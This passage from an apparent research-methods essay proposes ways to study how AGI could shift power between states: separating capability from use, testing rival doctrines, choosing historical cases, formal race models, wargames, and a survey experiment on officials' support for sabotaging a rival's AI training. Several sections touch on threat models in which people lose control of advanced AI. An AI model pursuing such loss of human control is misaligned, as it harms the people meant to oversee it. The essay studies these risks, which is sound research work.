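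- finish, without help, half of the research tasks that take a specialist at an AI company a month
- find and exploit unknown weaknesses in a well-defended computer network
- write a supply plan for an army division that experienced planners accept without major changes
- design a submarine detector that beats the best existing one in a trial at sea

Each item also needs a cost and a success rate. A system that designs a good detector once in a thousand attempts, at great expense, would matter much less than one that does it routinely.

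Studying one application at a time would miss whatever a state gains when one system improves many things at once. Researchers should therefore compare a state with one system that has all four capabilities to a state with four separate tools, one for each capability. If both states gain equally, the system's generality has added no benefit.

Survey answers can depend on which use of AI a question describes. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, asks about six military uses of AI separately. On a scale from 1 to 7, British respondents rated the use of AI to find supply routes in satellite images at 5.08 on average, compared with 4.61 across all six uses. But all six are specific tasks, and people might answer differently if asked about one AI that could do all of them.

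### Separating capability from use

A study should measure what a system can do separately from how much of a government's work it does. Suppose one country's AI could do 80% of its defence ministry's office work, but officials give it only a tenth of that work, so it does 8% of the total. A rival's AI could do only 60%, but officials there give it half of that, so it does 30% of the total despite being less capable.

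Henry and Shattuck recommend "diffusion scorecards", which would track how widely each country uses AI. They also want analysts to look at measurable things such as access to critical minerals, secure electricity supplies and the computing done each month to train models. These figures indicate only how much AI a country could build or run, so a scorecard would also need to measure whether its ministries use it.

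Researchers could organise their findings using the five mechanisms CNAS lists by which AGI could change a country's power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects at home and abroad. CNAS also distinguishes four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it. A study could examine one mechanism in one phase, such as economic growth while only one country has AGI, and state how much use of AI it assumes.

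### Predictions that conflict

Evidence is most useful when rival theories predict different things. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori and co-authors sort expert opinion into three camps. Supporters of the "dominance" doctrine expect that the first country to automate AI research will keep extending its lead, with its developers still in control of the AI. Supporters of the "extinction" doctrine expect similar progress but think people will lose control. The "replacement" camp expects AI to take over many jobs without overturning the balance of power between states.

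Measuring whether the gap between the leading country and its rivals widens after the leader automates its research would be more useful than measuring the speed of progress or economic growth. Faster progress would not show whether dominance or extinction is more likely, and economic growth is compatible with all three outcomes.

Suppose supporters of dominance give an 80% chance that the gap will widen within two years, while supporters of replacement give 20%. If the gap then widens, someone who had thought the two doctrines equally likely should raise the probability of dominance to 80%, because 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. If both camps had given an 80% chance of a wider gap, the same observation would have left that probability at 50%.

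Researchers should write down such predictions before they collect data. Kempkey and colleagues did something similar by starting from a null hypothesis, a default assumption to test against the evidence. They did not model how their three paths to catastrophe affect one another, but a later study could. For example, a war that spreads terrorism might also bring in a great power.

Researchers should record the date, the exact version of each model and the full instructions it received. They should also say what would make the result out of date, such as a model that can do twice as many of the listed tasks. Others could then repeat the study on a newer model and check whether the conclusion still holds.

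### Choosing historical comparisons

Historical comparison takes few resources, but researchers can easily choose a case that gives the answer they want. Frelinger and Mueller draw lessons from what made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. In the Perry World House article *The Path of Most Resistance*, Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, prefers a different comparison. She argues that AGI would be an information technology and therefore "non-kinetic", meaning it would have no physical effect in war until someone connected it to weapons or infrastructure.

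Dumbacher compares how states have controlled the two kinds of technology. States signed binding treaties on kinetic technologies such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. UN expert groups produced only non-binding recommendations for the internet, and no international agreement restricts the automation of military processes. She concludes that AGI is unlikely to get stricter controls than these.

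Two of her cases don't fit the theory neatly. She lists the use of radio frequencies as non-kinetic, yet the International Telecommunication Union's Radio Regulations are a binding treaty. She lists autonomous weapons as kinetic, but the only control she gives for them is a political declaration. Because she has only three non-kinetic technologies and six kinetic ones, two exceptions matter a good deal.

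Future studies would do better to choose the relevant features first and then look for cases that have them. For arms control, two features that seem important are whether outsiders can see what a country is doing and whether the technology could kill huge numbers of people. Biological weapons are hard for outsiders to detect and could be extremely deadly. States banned them in a treaty with weak enforcement, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. If AGI has the same two features, a treaty is more likely than Dumbacher expects, though states might not comply with it.

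The best historical comparison depends on the research question. Nuclear history is useful for studying how leaders react to the fear of a first strike. Electricity or the aircraft carrier would be better for studying the speed of adoption. A study of sabotage could start with Stuxnet, the cyberattack that slowed Iran's uranium enrichment.

### Formal models and games

A formal model uses equations to show what follows from stated assumptions. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the chance to strike first makes the competition worse.

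The result for repeated rounds is surprising because, in a standard repeated prisoner's dilemma, the fear of later retaliation can keep both players cooperating. Readers should check which assumption explains the difference. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is much more hopeful and concludes that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, aims to provide a "mathematically neutral" model that policymakers could use to compare strategies. Even if the mathematics is neutral, someone still has to decide how bad it is to lose the race and how likely an accident is.

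Models are most useful for finding the assumption that determines the answer. In the earlier example, two states can each be careful or hurry to build superintelligence. If its rival is careful, a state does better by hurrying unless that raises the winner's chance of losing control from 5% to more than about 19%. The model shows that this risk is worth trying to estimate, though it cannot show whether the real figure is 10% or 30%.

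Games with human players can reveal actions that no modeller thought of. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a game in which teams play governments and technology companies. The companies tended to stress safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in private. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop whoever was ahead.

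Such games provide little statistical evidence. Because the players react to one another, a game with twelve people counts as one observation, not twelve. The rules may also push players towards certain choices, as in crisis simulations with language models.

CNAS wants the US government to hold an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. The organisers would learn more by running it several times and changing one fact in the scenario between runs, such as how long China's lead would last. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which Predd and colleagues run as a series, could be adapted this way too.

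### Survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give people different versions of a story and compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference probably comes from the version they read.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) used this method to study automated nuclear threats. Respondents read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia and warned NATO not to intervene. In some versions Vladimir Putin kept control of Russia's nuclear weapons, and in others a computer would launch them automatically. In the first study, with 800 members of the British public, respondents put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated.

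Schwartz and Horowitz registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results. They repeated the study with less dramatic wording, removing a sentence that said a computer would make the final decision, and then ran it with 117 British members of Parliament. The advantage of automated threats appeared in some form in all three studies, but not consistently.

### An experiment on support for sabotage

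The same method could test part of Hendrycks and colleagues' theory by measuring whether news that a rival has automated AI research makes officials more willing to support sabotage.

An informal experiment, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, has a weakness that future studies should avoid. Participants read a story in which their security advisers saw a plausible threat to the nation's existence and unanimously recommended a military strike, and 38% authorised it. The reported results give no figure for people who answered the same question without that advice, so the cause of the support is unclear.

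A better version would change only one phrase between groups. All the officials would read that a rival country's leading AI company had released a model about as good as the best one at home. Half would then read that, according to intelligence agencies, AI now does nearly all of that company's AI research. The other half would read the same sentence with "customer service" in place of "AI research". Everyone would then say whether they supported a secret cyberattack to spoil the company's next training run.

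Researchers should ask about missile strikes in a separate question. Henry and Shattuck report that conference participants generally thought attacks on data centres to stop AGI were unlikely, and worried more about cyberattacks and other actions short of open war. Researchers should also ask the officials, before showing them the news, how long they expect a lead in AI to last. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the news should have the largest effect on officials who expect a lasting lead.

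Suppose 20% of officials would support the cyberattack without the important news, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 35%. They usually accept a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none. They also usually want 80% power, which means that if the rise is real, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it. On the bell curve used for such calculations, these standards correspond to 1.96 and 0.84. The number of people needed in each group is:

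(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ (0.35 − 0.20)²

= 7.84 × 0.3875 ÷ 0.0225 = about 135

The middle part reflects how much the answers vary by chance. The last part is the square of the difference, so small effects need very large samples. Detecting a rise half as large, from 20% to 27.5%, would take about 500 people per group.

Two groups of 135 would require 270 officials, who would be hard to recruit. Few people work on these decisions, they are busy, and many would need permission to answer questions about secret attacks. The officials who know the most may also face the most restrictions on replying. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of 111 practitioners, of whom only 42 answered the specialist questions on nuclear weapons and 25 answered those on chemical and biological weapons. If officials responded at the 14%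 rate of a recent poll of American IR scholars, researchers would have to invite about 1,900 of them.

With 117 people split into two groups, a study could reliably detect a rise from 20% only if it reached about 43%. Schwartz and Horowitz dealt with this by showing each member of Parliament every version of the threat in random order. They cite research in which comparing each person's responses to different versions reduced standard errors, the usual measure of chance variation, by 20–58%. A similar reduction here would lower the number of officials needed from 270 to between about 50 and 170.

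For the sabotage study, both the officials and the customer-service group could answer before and after the news. Some participants might guess the study's purpose or repeat their first answer to stay consistent. Schwartz and Horowitz cite evidence that these problems are usually small, but when the subject is sabotage, officials may be warier than ordinary respondents.

Researchers could also start with the public, who are much easier to recruit. A review by Joshua Kertzer compared how elites and the public responded in 162 paired experiments. The effects went in the same direction in more than 98% of cases and were of similar size in almost 90%. The two groups differ more on nuclear issues. In Schwartz and Horowitz's studies, the public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the members of Parliament did not. The groups might also differ more on sabotage against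 a nuclear power, so a public survey is better for improving the questions than for replacing a survey of officials.

Even a well-run study would leave much uncertain. If 20% of both groups supported the cyberattack, the true difference could still be nearly ten points in either direction. If support rose to 35%, most officials would still be against it, and they would face no consequences for their survey answers. That result would show that one step in the argument for sabotage is plausible, at least in the country surveyed.

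### What scholars have proposed

Research on sabotage could complement this experiment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several open questions, including whether sabotage would keep working as defences improved and attackers used up their methods. Another is whether AI projects could be secure enough to keep the technology from terrorists but still open enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage. Historians could help answer a third question, how often states have sabotaged one another's projects in peacetime. Most known examples come from wartime.

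*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes studying pairs of actors whose interests conflict, such as AI systems and states, or companies and the public. It also asks whether AI models with different training come to use power in similar ways. Researchers could start studying this question now by giving the same tasks to models from several companies.

The agenda in Henry and Shattuck is more practical. It covers how much people in different countries overtrust machines, who controls the energy and minerals that AI needs, and how AI spreads through companies and governments. Conference participants preferred fitting AGI into existing strategic theories to inventing new ones. That is a sensible starting point, provided researchers also say which results would show that the old theories fail.

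RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI focuses on defence planning, deterrence and how technological competition affects the world order. These topics are closer to the traditional concerns of IR than Sticher's agenda, which looks beyond military affairs. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which reports an early survey of Americans, proposed testing how people's opinions change when they receive accurate information about American and Chinese AI. This older proposal would also be easy to revive, and a version for officials could show whether better information makes them calmer, as Kreps's argument implies, or more alarmed.

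### Institutions that would make this easier

Researchers need a panel of officials who agree to answer questions regularly. One model is the *Snap Polls*, short surveys that the Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project sends to IR scholars at American universities. In June 2025, 753 of the 5,292 scholars contacted replied. That would be enough for an experiment on scholars, but the response rate has fallen from about a third in 2014 to 14%. A panel of officials would probably have to be smaller, promise anonymity and ask only a few questions at a time.

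Future studies also need independent ways to test AI. A respondent to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey complained that policymakers depended on industry and had "no independent capacity for evaluation". Henry and Shattuck recommend open test suites, which would let scholars in different countries check the same capabilities. Some tests should stay private, because developers could otherwise train models to pass them.

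Sharing data would help small teams. The Institute for Security and Technology has invited other researchers to analyse its survey responses. Journals could accept a study for publication before anyone knows the results, so that a finding of no effect would still appear. They could also print short updates when researchers repeat a study on newer models.

Evidence from China is the hardest gap to fill. Henry and Shattuck suggest unofficial exchanges among universities, AI laboratories and defence specialists. Researchers from both countries could use these exchanges to agree on one questionnaire and then run it in their own countries, though Chinese officials might not feel free to answer honestly.
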